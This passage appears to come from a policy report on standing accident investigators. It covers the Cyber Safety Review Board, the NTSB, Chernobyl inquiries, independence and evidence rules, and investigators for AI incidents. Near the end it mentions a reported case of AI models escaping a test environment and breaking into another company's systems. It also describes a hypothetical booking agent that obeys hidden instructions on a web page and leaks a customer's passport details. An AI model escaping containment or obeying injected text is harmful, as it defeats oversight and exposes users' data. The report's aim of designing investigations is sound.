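| Evidence | Voluntary | Subpoenas, if two-thirds of the federal members voting agreed |
| Staff | Borrowed from CISA | Permanent staff, whom the Secretary would assign |
| Who chose the chair | The Secretary | The Secretary |

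Under the bill, the chair would first have asked for information and turned to a subpoena only if the answer was inadequate. Documents that a company handed over on request would have received legal protections that subpoenaed documents would not, which would have given companies a reason to cooperate early. Members from industry would not have been allowed to vote on subpoenas, presumably because they might have helped force a competitor to hand over its files.

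No member of Congress had introduced the bill by mid-2024. On January 20, 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the acting Secretary removed the members of every advisory committee in the department. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee defended the decision, saying new leaders should be able to decide the board's future. The department said in February that it would bring the board back "at the right time". In May four Democratic senators were still asking it to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*.

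The draft bill would probably have prevented the board from being left empty, because it required the Secretary to maintain a board with members from seven named federal bodies. It would not have guaranteed that the same people continued the Salt Typhoon investigation, because the bill did not limit the Secretary's power to replace them. A board created by statute can also go without money, as the Chemical Safety Board did for its first seven years.

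### Bodies that were ready before the first accident

Several European countries have given investigators authority over a technology before it had a serious accident, or over accidents of almost any kind. Britain, for example, provided for a Space Accident Investigation Authority in regulations of July 2021, and the government gave the role to the existing Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The first attempt to launch satellites into orbit from Britain failed on January 9, 2023, though nobody was hurt. The launch company, Virgin Orbit, suspected a dislodged fuel filter. It led the technical investigation itself, so the failure hardly tested the new authority.

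Britain took a similar approach to self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving these vehicles in order to understand and reduce risk, and it states that they are not there to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises and obtain evidence. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Parliament therefore set the inspectors' powers before manufacturers had authorised vehicles on the road or a crash to dispute.

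The Netherlands and Finland have gone further. The Dutch Safety Board opened in 2005, replacing a board that covered only transport. A fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000 and a café fire in Volendam on New Year's night 2001 had fallen outside the old board's remit, so the government had needed special commissions to investigate them. The new board can investigate in nearly every sector, and its investigations can therefore cover software.

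In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They forged certificates for Google and others. Dutch government websites also depended on the company. The Dutch Safety Board reported in 2012 that the people running public bodies paid too little attention to digital safety. It has since investigated computer failures in hospitals and, in 2021, a flaw in Citrix remote-access software that exposed many organisations to attack. It also investigated the Dutch response to COVID-19 and published the first of three reports in February 2022, ten months before the US Congress dropped its own commission.

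Finland's Safety Investigation Authority investigates aviation, rail, shipping and other serious accidents, and Finnish law also allows investigations of exceptional events that are not accidents in the ordinary sense. In spring 2024 an intruder copied the personal data of pupils, parents and staff from the City of Helsinki's education division. The intruder got in through a remote-access server on which the city had not installed an available update. Finland opened a safety investigation within weeks, and the authority published its report in June 2025.

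These examples show that a general safety board can investigate a software failure without waiting for a new law. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a competent engineer can recognise an outdated server as a fault, and because DigiNotar and Helsinki were both local organisations within the investigators' jurisdiction. A Dutch or Finnish board investigating an AI agent would probably need records from an American company.

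### What starts an investigation

A board with powers and money still needs a trigger for starting an investigation. A mandatory trigger requires the board to investigate whenever some condition is met, while a discretionary one lets somebody choose whether it investigates. Most standing boards have both.

Aviation relies heavily on a duty to investigate. European Union law requires a safety investigation of every accident to most types of civil aircraft, and of every serious incident, one in which an accident was highly probable. A near-collision between two airliners can therefore lead to an investigation even if nobody is hurt. An airline cannot avoid the investigation by lobbying, and starting one does not imply that anyone did wrong.

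The Cyber Safety Review Board's history shows what can happen when officials treat a duty as discretionary. Security Boulevard's *The Establishment of a Cyber Safety Review Board* (2021) quotes the order establishing the board, under which the board "shall be convened" after an incident serious enough for the government to set up a special coordination group. SolarWinds was such an incident, and the order made reviewing it the board's first task. The Secretary and the head of CISA assigned Log4j instead, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds.

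The department said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that repeating the work would waste resources. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that a review would have had to document serious negligence by the government. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had long known about a flaw that the hackers used, and that no official review of SolarWinds had examined this. Wyden and other critics argued that an investigation might have helped prevent the 2023 intrusion. The department rejected that argument, and it can't be settled now. But the episode shows that a mandatory trigger has little force if the official it binds can ignore it and no outsider can enforce it.

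Yet the same discretion allowed the board to review the Log4j vulnerability, which had caused no known disaster in critical infrastructure. A trigger based only on damage would have excluded it. The board concluded from its first review that it did not want "bright line" thresholds and preferred to leave the choice to senior officials.

Witnesses at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee disagreed with the board on this (hearing record, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, distinguished a board's independence in conducting an investigation from its independence in choosing what to investigate. He wanted clear, public criteria for choosing cases and regular reviews of both the criteria and the choices. John Miller, who represented the technology industry, also asked for published criteria.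 Under their proposal, officials could still make the final choice but would have to explain it.

Mandatory triggers can also cause problems by requiring more investigations than a board can carry out. The Chemical Safety Board's statute, for example, covers far more accidents than its small staff can investigate. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the board for leaving most of these accidents uninvestigated. A board that cannot meet its legal duty still has to choose which cases to investigate, but it does so without openly stating its criteria.

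An investigative body created in advance also has to learn that an event has happened. The 1990 act required the Chemical Safety Board to write a rule making companies report chemical releases. The board issued the rule in 2020, after environmental groups sued. Until then it relied mostly on news reports and calls to a federal emergency hotline. Those sources work for an explosion that a whole town can hear, but they would work badly for an AI failure recorded only in the developer's own logs.

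Thresholds based on harm are easy to apply because people can count deaths and estimate damage, but they start an investigation only after serious harm has occurred. The stuck valve at the Ohio reactor, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, would not have met any such threshold. Near misses like this one are numerous and hard to define. Aviation can manage them because decades of reporting have produced agreed examples, such as a near collision that forces a pilot to swerve. AI has no such list yet, and a company could reasonably argue about whether an agent that left its test environment without doing damage had nearly caused a disaster or had only misbehaved.

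One workable design would require the board to investigate when harm passes a high threshold, let it choose which cases to investigate below that, and make it publish its reasons whenever it declines a serious near miss. Companies would have a separate duty to report incidents, so that the board has cases to choose from. The high threshold would keep the number of mandatory investigations manageable, and the published reasons would make it harder to repeat the SolarWinds decision quietly. Current American proposals still have to make these choices, including Senator Ed Markey's, which *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes.

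### Whether to settle the design early

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the general argument for preparation in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They think binding international rules on AI may be possible only after a crisis, when decision-makers will have too little time to negotiate from scratch. So they recommend drafting agreements in advance. They also want governments to prepare emergency powers, including rapid requests for data, that would take effect automatically under specified conditions and be subject to court oversight and public scrutiny.

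Wilkinson and colleagues' example of a ready-made draft is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had existed for years before there was enough political support to pass it. The example supports the claim that a draft saves time, but it is less useful as evidence about disasters, because the amendment concerned a treaty on chemicals and no sudden accident prompted it. The paper's discussion of COVID-19 is more relevant. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the pandemic was large and urgent enough to force cooperation but produced few lasting institutions, partly because the World Health Organization was already weak and the facts were in dispute. An investigator with a reputation from earlier work could at least reduce disputes over the facts.

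AI already has a small example of people seeking an independent investigation after an incident. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30, a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the White House to open an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. If a standing board had existed, the coalition could have written to an investigator that already had its own powers.

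Lawmakers who design an investigator before the first accident may prepare for the wrong one. They might write rules for chatbots and then face an accident with autonomous trading software. This risk is less serious if the design can be revised, as Herr's history of the NTSB shows. The United States had an air accident investigator in the 1920s, but the board took its present form only in the 1970s, after half a century of disputes over its membership, size and independence. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly suggest fixing the scope and function of an agreement in advance and leaving the details adjustable. For an investigator, this could mean putting entry, evidence and funding into the statute, and leaving the list of reportable events to regulations that officials can change in months. Investigators of steamboats, reactors and aircraft have all needed to see records and question witnesses,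 and an investigator of AI will too, whatever the accident is.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's history suggests a less familiar danger, that a weak early body can take the place of a stronger one. Government auditors at first found that the board had failed to review SolarWinds. The department replied that the Log4j report and earlier research had met the order's intent, and the auditors accepted the Log4j report together with a secret review by the National Security Council. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes. Without the board, it would have been harder to claim that the public had received an inquiry into SolarWinds. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive who had helped to write a plan for a cyber equivalent of the NTSB, told ProPublica that the government had adopted none of the plan's recommendations. She was still surprised that it had created a board at all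 and wanted to improve it, but that required a law, and the draft had no sponsor.

An authority created before a disaster must also pay investigators while they have nothing to investigate. Robert Silvers, who chaired the Cyber Safety Review Board, argued that a new agency with professional staff would be very expensive, take many years to build and draw scarce specialists away from the rest of government. The last problem is especially serious for AI, because frontier developers can pay specialists far more than a government can. His alternative was to use volunteers, who were cheap but had little time and often worked for companies with an interest in the result.

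The British space authority and the Dutch board suggest a less costly arrangement, in which an existing investigator takes on the new subject and its staff work on aircraft accidents or factory fires when the new technology has had no accidents. They already know how to secure a site, interview a frightened witness and write a useful report. They would still have to hire or borrow people who understand how developers train AI models, and a general board might neglect a subject that rarely produces an accident. A small permanent AI team inside such a board could practise on near misses, which would also give it work in years without a disaster.

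A government that will not pay even for this could copy the British law on inquiries and enact the powers now without appointing anyone. Such a law would have spared the Deepwater Horizon commission from waiting in vain for the Senate to grant it powers. But a minister or president would still decide whether to use the powers, as the sub-postmasters in the British Post Office's Horizon scandal found, and the team of investigators would be assembled only after the accident.

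## Independence: who appoints, pays and can dismiss the investigators

An inquiry can have every legal power and still reach the conclusion that suits whoever appoints its members or supplies its facts. A government or company can appoint sympathetic members, dismiss awkward ones, underfund or understaff the inquiry, narrow its scope, or hold back its report. The government or company can also be the only party that knows how the technology works. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government misled a group of international experts by controlling the facts, even though it could not dismiss the experts.

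### Two reports on Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test of its electrical supply. That August, a Soviet delegation presented its account to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) based its report, INSAG-1, on that account. INSAG-1 described weaknesses in the reactor but put most of the blame on the operators, who had supposedly broken a series of rules.

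Valery Legasov, who led the delegation, was a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, whose director had been the scientific head of the project behind this type of reactor. The delegation did not tell the meeting about a fault in the emergency shutdown. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, but these rods had a graphite section below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. If nearly all the rods were fully withdrawn when the operators pressed the emergency button, graphite first replaced water at the bottom of the core, and the power there rose for a few seconds. Engineers had seen this happen at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes but did not make them.

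In 1992, after two groups of Soviet experts had re-examined the accident, INSAG issued a revised report, INSAG-7, which withdrew several of the accusations. INSAG-1 had stated, for example, that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods, and to the failure to act on earlier warnings. It did not clear the operators, who had left fewer rods in the core than the rules required.

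INSAG-1 can reasonably be defended, because only the Soviet government had the data and other countries with reactors needed some account quickly. Part of the later change also came from better calculations and a more open political climate. The second round of investigators was not entirely neutral either, since Nikolai Shteynberg, who led one of the groups, had worked as an engineer at Chernobyl. But he did not depend on the reactor's designers, and INSAG could now check one Soviet account against another.

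### Why the NTSB left the Department of Transportation

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. The board therefore had to judge the work of another part of its own department.

The DC-10 airliner's cargo door illustrates the difficulty. In June 1972 a door came off over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door, but the FAA accepted a voluntary programme from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

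Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act at the end of that year. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Act cut the board's ties to the department and authorised it to evaluate other government agencies involved in transport safety. Congress explained in the law that the board's conclusions might be critical of a federal agency or its officials, and that no agency could do that job properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all the others. Separation made it harder for a transportation secretary to discourage the board from criticising the FAA, though it would not have forced the FAA to fix the DC-10.

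The older arrangement, a board inside a ministry, has some advantages. The board can share the ministry's experts and offices, and the minister can act on its findings directly. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is still part of the Department for Transport and has a good reputation. It relies on law and custom to keep officials from interfering with its inspectors.

The 1974 Act also protected the NTSB's membership. No more than three of its five members may come from one political party, and at least three must have relevant professional expertise. The president could remove a member before the end of a five-year term only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

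### Dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

On May 5, 2025, the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman and a Democrat, with immediate effect. The short email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, and Brown sued. Flying's *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired by White House* reported that aviation experts could not recall a recent president intervening directly in the board's composition. The Senate confirmed Brown's replacement, John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive, by 50 votes to 45 in February 2026, while the lawsuit was still running. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) describes a vote along party lines. Two weeks after the confirmation, the White House dismissed a Republican member, Todd Inman, who told Fortune (2026) that it was "a political hit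 job".

Brown's case depended on that of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom President Trump had also removed. FTC members had the same kind of protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be free to remove the officials who use it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court regards as executive. The Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. On the same day, it upheld the removal protection of Federal Reserve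 governors in a separate case.

That left room to argue that a safety board, which cannot make rules or punish a company, is different. In 1999 Chief Judge Edwards of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the NTSB "does not function as a traditional regulatory or adjudicatory body". But the board can issue subpoenas and, more like a court, hears appeals from pilots and mariners whom the FAA or the Coast Guard has penalised.

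Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected Brown's claim on October 31, 2026. She held that Congress cannot shield NTSB members from removal because they wield executive power. She also dismissed his claim of racial discrimination, though he may refile it. According to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (Moore, 2026), she counted accident investigation itself among the executive functions. On that reasoning, Congress could not restore the protection just by moving the pilots' appeals to another body. A higher court may disagree with this trial judge's ruling, but anyone drafting a law for an American investigating board should now assume that the president can dismiss its members at will.

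The democratic argument for that power, which Texas Standard quotes from the majority opinion, is that voters can hold a president responsible for what officials do only if the president can replace those officials. This is a good argument about an agency that tells companies what to do, but a weaker one about a board whose main job is to explain accidents. It is weakest when the explanation involves the president's own agencies, because the actor, in Bovens's terms, could then dismiss the forum. Trump never explained Brown's removal, so nobody outside the White House can say whether it was connected to an investigation.

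The Congressional Research Service lists some safeguards that the ruling appears to allow. The Senate can still refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can require a quorum before a board acts, or a supermajority vote so that one party cannot decide alone.

The NTSB already has a quorum rule, which requires three members for the board to act formally. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that a retirement due on October 2 would leave exactly three unless a new member arrived first. The president could then stop the board from acting formally by dismissing one more member, even though the rule is meant to restrain him.

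Board members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, but career staff do most of the investigating. A law could therefore rely more on the staff, for example by requiring the board to publish the staff's factual reports whatever the members conclude. The Court did not decide how far the president's removal power extends below the top officials, so the staff's protection from dismissal may also be challenged in court.

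### Money, vacancies and the Chemical Safety Board

A government can get rid of an investigator without dismissing anyone, by ending its funding. In its *Budget Request FY 2027*, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) tells Congress that the president proposes to give it no funding and close it. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, counts this as the sixth such attempt since 2017.

Congress has refused every time. For fiscal year 2026 it gave the Chemical Safety Board $14 million in a package that passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget as the new fiscal year approached. A stopgap law signed on September 2 keeps federal agencies funded until December 11, 2026, unless Congress passes full appropriations sooner, according to the National Law Review's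 *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. In late 2026, the board is therefore still working, on a temporary budget. In August it published its final report on a fatal explosion at a Pennsylvania coke plant and an update on a gas release that killed two workers in West Virginia, as Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release* reported.

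Besides alleging duplication, the administration complains, in a statement quoted by the law firm Fisher Phillips, that the board produces "unprompted studies" and recommends policies it has no authority to enforce. That complaint would apply to nearly every safety board in the world, including the NTSB. Congress deliberately separated the power to recommend from the power to enforce.

The safeguard here is that Congress, not the president, decides the budget. American law also requires the NTSB to send Congress a copy of any budget request when it sends one to the White House, so legislators can see what the agency requested before the president's staff changed it. These protections kept the Chemical Safety Board open, but they can't stop good investigators from leaving an employer that might close next year. They also don't fill empty seats on the Chemical Safety Board, which has not had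 its full five members since 2011, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

An agency can lose staff even when nobody attacks it. The NTSB shrank from 445 employees in fiscal year 2024 to 416 in September 2025 because of retirements, other departures and a government-wide hiring freeze. Exemptions from the freeze helped it fill investigators' posts.

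### South Korea moves its accident board

On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at Muan airport in South Korea with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that held navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 people. The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board belonged to the transport ministry, which was also responsible for airport safety standards. Current and former ministry officials took part in the board's work. Asia Business Daily's *Strengthening Independence in Aircraft Accident Investigations and Communication with Bereaved Families* reported that bereaved families called this "self-investigation".

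By the first anniversary the board had not published its report. Police had searched its offices for documents, and on December 22, 2025, parliament voted to open its own inquiry (Kim, 2025, *South Korea parliament passes bill to launch probe*).

In January 2026 parliament amended the law on accident investigation, and on February 28 the board moved from the transport ministry to the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which works under the prime minister (OhmyNews gives the dates and the families' response). The board may have up to 11 members, only two of them full-time (Jeong 2026). Its new chair, an aerospace professor, Choi Ki-young, began a three-year, part-time term in July.

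The reform removes the conflict of interest that the families objected to most, much as the American law of 1974 removed a similar one. But it leaves the board inside the government, and the families say it does not go far enough. They want permanent posts for the investigators, many of whom are on fixed-term contracts, and less reliance on outside contractors for the central studies. Part-time members have an advantage in a country with few major crashes, because professors and engineers can keep up with their fields between accidents.

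The families also want the board to throw out its earlier findings and start again. Those findings may be wrong, but a board has to be able to resist pressure from victims as well as from ministries. It could re-examine the evidence without agreeing in advance to reject its findings.

### Who sets the scope and who releases the report

The choice of scope can decide an inquiry's result before it begins, as when officials had the Cyber Safety Review Board examine Log4j rather than SolarWinds. NASA's standing plan for major accidents let it activate an investigating board on the day the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003. But NASA had also written the board's charter, which made NASA employees the board's support staff and had the board report to the head of NASA.

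Members of Congress objected, and the chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, persuaded NASA to revise the charter. The board added outside members, hired its own staff, and widened its inquiry from the foam that had struck the wing to budgets, schedules and management. Its August 2003 report concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. A narrower inquiry could have correctly explained the hole in the wing but missed why managers had grown used to foam strikes. AI companies set similar limits when they write the terms on which outsiders may examine an incident.

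A company can also try to control what an investigator publishes. In August 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia killed two workers. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. When the Chemical Safety Board planned a public meeting, Bayer claimed that a law on port security made many of the documents secret, and the board postponed the meeting. In April 2009 the head of Bayer CropScience admitted to a House committee that the company had made this claim partly to prevent a public debate about methyl isocyanate. The board held its meeting that week.

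Security can justify withholding part of a report, perhaps when it concerns a plant that stores poison gas. The safeguard is to let someone other than the company decide what to withhold. The Chemical Safety Board's statute also prevents other federal agencies from reviewing the Board's reports, so a regulator cannot soften a passage about itself.

### The party system and the expertise problem

The people who understand a technology best often work for the company that made it. Investigators may misread the evidence without their help, but involving them means the company can influence what the investigators examine and how they interpret it. A board cannot solve this just by hiring its own engineers, because those who know the current design have usually learned it from the manufacturer.

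Under its party system, the NTSB invites organisations whose people or products were involved, such as the airline, the aircraft manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union, to lend technical specialists. The FAA takes part by law. The parties help to examine wreckage, run tests and check the factual record in working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. They do not take part in the board's analysis, but they can submit their own proposed findings. Lawyers, insurers and representatives of the injured may not join.

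The crash of USAir flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994 shows what the NTSB gains and risks by letting manufacturers take part in its investigations. The Boeing 737 rolled over and dived, killing 132 people, and the investigators came to suspect the rudder. Boeing argued that the first officer might have pushed the wrong pedal, which was a convenient explanation for the company. But Boeing also ran many of the tests, and one of its engineers noticed in the results that a jammed hydraulic valve could send the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. In 1999, after more than four years, the NTSB concluded that this had probably happened.

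The NTSB had by then asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study how it worked. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) found that the board depended on the parties' knowledge, and that this became risky in complex accidents where the aircraft's design was in question. A manufacturer facing large damages claims has an interest in the answer, and the board sometimes had no staff who could check the manufacturer's analysis. RAND also found that the board's staff were badly overworked, which made them more dependent on the parties. It recommended keeping the system and adding independent help from universities, government laboratories and other outside experts.

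The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company released information about the case. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about the Alaska Airlines door plug after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters. These penalties address unauthorized disclosures, but they are less useful against an engineer who sincerely believes in the employer's design and leads a working group away from examining it. The remedy for that is a second expert with no stake in the design, as RAND proposed.

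### Rocket companies that investigate themselves

In American commercial spaceflight, the maker has a much larger role. When a licensed rocket fails, the company usually leads the investigation under a plan it has agreed with the FAA, which observes. The company cannot fly that rocket again until the FAA either accepts the findings and planned corrections or decides that another launch would not endanger the public.

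The Government Accountability Office reviewed this arrangement in December 2023. It counted 50 mishaps between 2000 and January 2023, and the companies led the investigations of 49. The NTSB led the other, after Virgin Galactic's *SpaceShipTwo* broke up over California in 2014 and killed the co-pilot. The auditors found that the FAA had never properly evaluated whether company-led investigations work, and recommended that it do so.

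There are reasonable arguments for leaving these investigations to the company. Its engineers know the rocket and have the flight data. They also have a strong motive to find the fault, because the next rocket may carry a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of these failures hurt nobody. An outside team would also need months to learn a design that the company might already be changing.

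But a company's interest in fixing a fault does not give it a reason to publicise its own mistakes or its regulator's. In the *SpaceShipTwo* case, the co-pilot had unlocked part of the tail too early. The NTSB also faulted the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to guard against a single human error, and criticised the FAA's handling of the safety review. If the company had led the investigation, subject to FAA approval, its investigators would have had less reason to scrutinise either organisation.

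In June 2015 a SpaceX Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke apart in flight. SpaceX employees held 11 of the 12 seats on the investigating team, and an FAA official held the other. The team concluded that a metal strut from a supplier had probably failed because of a defect in the material. NASA ran its own review and agreed that the strut assembly was the likely source of the failure, but it blamed a design error by SpaceX, which had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place without enough testing. NASA could run this review because it was a paying customer with access to the data and had its own rocket engineers.

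## Obtaining and preserving the evidence

NASA could disagree with SpaceX about the lost Falcon 9 because it had flight data from sensors that engineers had fitted to the rocket before launch. Investigators can question witnesses and measure broken metal after an accident, but they can read a record only if somebody made it beforehand and nobody has erased it.

Aviation investigations handle evidence through six measures: a recorder fitted before the accident, a duty to preserve evidence, control of the site, powers to compel evidence, custody, and the return of whatever the investigators no longer need. An AI investigation would need some version of each. Most of its evidence would be computer files, which a company can delete on a routine schedule before anyone realises they matter.

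### How aircraft came to carry recorders

After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, wrote a rule requiring a flight recorder. Wartime shortages delayed the device, and the board postponed the deadline three times before dropping the rule in 1944. It tried again in 1947 and gave up a year later because there was still no suitable recorder, according to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006).

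The third attempt worked. The Civil Aeronautics Board (1957) required large airliners that flew at high altitude to carry recorders from July 1958. The recorders had to log time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration. They scratched lines onto metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so a whole accident could occupy a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. Most early recorders sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where fire and impact often ruined the foil. Regulators later moved them towards the tail and required them to survive ten times as much shock.

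The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Air Regulations Amendments* (1964) added cockpit voice recorders, which the agency expected to supply first-hand information about accidents. But flight data recorders improved slowly. A 1972 rule required many more measurements, including flap position and the thrust of each engine, but only on aircraft types approved after September 1969. The Boeing 737 was an older type, so an airline could buy a new one and equip it to the 1957 standard. The NTSB and its predecessor kept asking for better recorders, and Grossi writes that the FAA repeatedly gave cost as its main reason for refusing.

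That saving made the crash of USAir flight 427 harder to investigate. Investigators had to decide whether the pilot or a jammed valve had moved the rudder, but the flight recorder had not recorded the position of the rudder or the pedals, which is partly why the investigation took so long. During the investigation, the NTSB urged the FAA to require every 737 to record both by the end of 1995. The FAA rejected that deadline, and its 1997 rule gave airlines until August 2001 to upgrade most of their existing aircraft.

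A recorder can also stop too early. Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after the crew reported smoke in the cockpit, killing all 229 people on board. Both recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water. The American and Canadian safety boards asked for voice recorders with their own ten-minute power supply. The FAA agreed within days and promised to propose a rule by the end of the summer, but took almost six years to do so.

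Voice recorders also have the weakness of recording in a loop. Early ones kept the last 30 minutes and later ones the last two hours, and they keep recording after a safe landing until someone cuts the power. After the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, nobody cut the power in time, and the recorder recorded over the audio of the accident.

In 2018, the NTSB asked for cockpit voice recorders to keep 25 hours of audio, citing nearly three dozen events in which two hours had been too short (Werfelman, *A Boost for CVRs*, 2018). Congress ordered the change in 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data*, 2026), and the FAA published its rule in February 2026 (FAA, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, 2026). The requirement covers airliners with 30 or more seats built since May 16, 2025. It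 will also cover certain other aircraft built from February 2027 (FAA, *InFO 26013*, 2026).

Regulators mostly learned what to record from accidents that investigators had struggled to explain. They had some reason to worry about cost, since each new measurement meant rewiring thousands of aircraft. Recording is easier for AI developers, because their systems can already log nearly everything an agent does. Developers need to decide how much to keep and for how long.

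### From the crash to the release of the wreckage

An airline's duty to preserve evidence begins when the accident happens, without waiting for a request from investigators. The federal rule in the eCFR, *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, requires the aircraft's operator to protect the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The operator must also keep all internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the board permits otherwise. Before the board arrives, people may move wreckage only to free someone, prevent further damage or protect the public, and they should sketch or photograph its original position if they can.

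Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except in some cases of suspected crime, and the board has the first right to examine wreckage and interview witnesses. Its investigator in charge decides who may approach the wreckage, though firefighters and other responders still run the emergency response.

Control of the evidence matters because some tests destroy what they examine. Once a laboratory has cut open a valve, nobody can test it intact. So the board alone decides which tests to run, who carries them out and who watches. A manufacturer can help with a test, as Boeing did after the USAir crash, but it can't run its own test first and then give the board what is left.

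The board has strong powers to obtain evidence that people do not volunteer. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section, its staff can enter the site after showing credentials and a written notice, and can inspect any related record during reasonable hours. Congress added the words "including an electronic record" in 2018. The board can also subpoena witnesses and evidence, including people's own phones and computers. Under another part of the Code, if someone disobeys a subpoena, the board must ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. A company with good lawyers can therefore delay the board, which is one reason the duty to preserve evidence has to come first.

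In 2024 Congress gave the board a power that suits software particularly well. The board may now require manufacturers, their suppliers and their parent companies to identify which sensor produced each number in a flight recording. Investigators need this information to interpret the recording. The board may also demand the design data it needs to run its own simulations, which makes it less dependent on the manufacturer's analysis. RAND had identified that dependence as a weakness in 1999.

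The board can take possession of wreckage and records for as long as it needs them. It then returns them, and the recipient signs for them. An investigator who copies a computer file has nothing to return, but still has to decide when to delete the private information in the copy.

For AI, these preservation rules would have to bind the developer as well as the operator. In aviation, the duty to keep internal documents falls on the aircraft's operator, usually an airline, and not on its manufacturer. A frontier developer often operates its own model, but when another company operates it, the developer still holds the weights and training records.

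### An ethical black box for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the machine's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it had caused an accident. They considered this necessary for holding anyone responsible, and doubted that the public would trust robots without it. They later helped to draft an open standard for such recorders in social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

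The proposal fits a robot that knocks someone over in a care home, where one machine contains most of the evidence. It is less complete for an AI agent, which may run on a cloud company's servers, use a second company's model and act on a third company's website, so a single box would miss much of what happened. The explanation may also lie in how the developer trained the model months earlier, which no record of the accident would contain.

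### The evidence an AI investigation would need

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a developer's model, and a customer asks it to find a hotel. The agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and, following them, sends the customer's passport details to a stranger. Security specialists call this attack *prompt injection*. By the time the customer complains, the hidden text may have disappeared from the page.

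Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need in such a case. They put the evidence into three groups:

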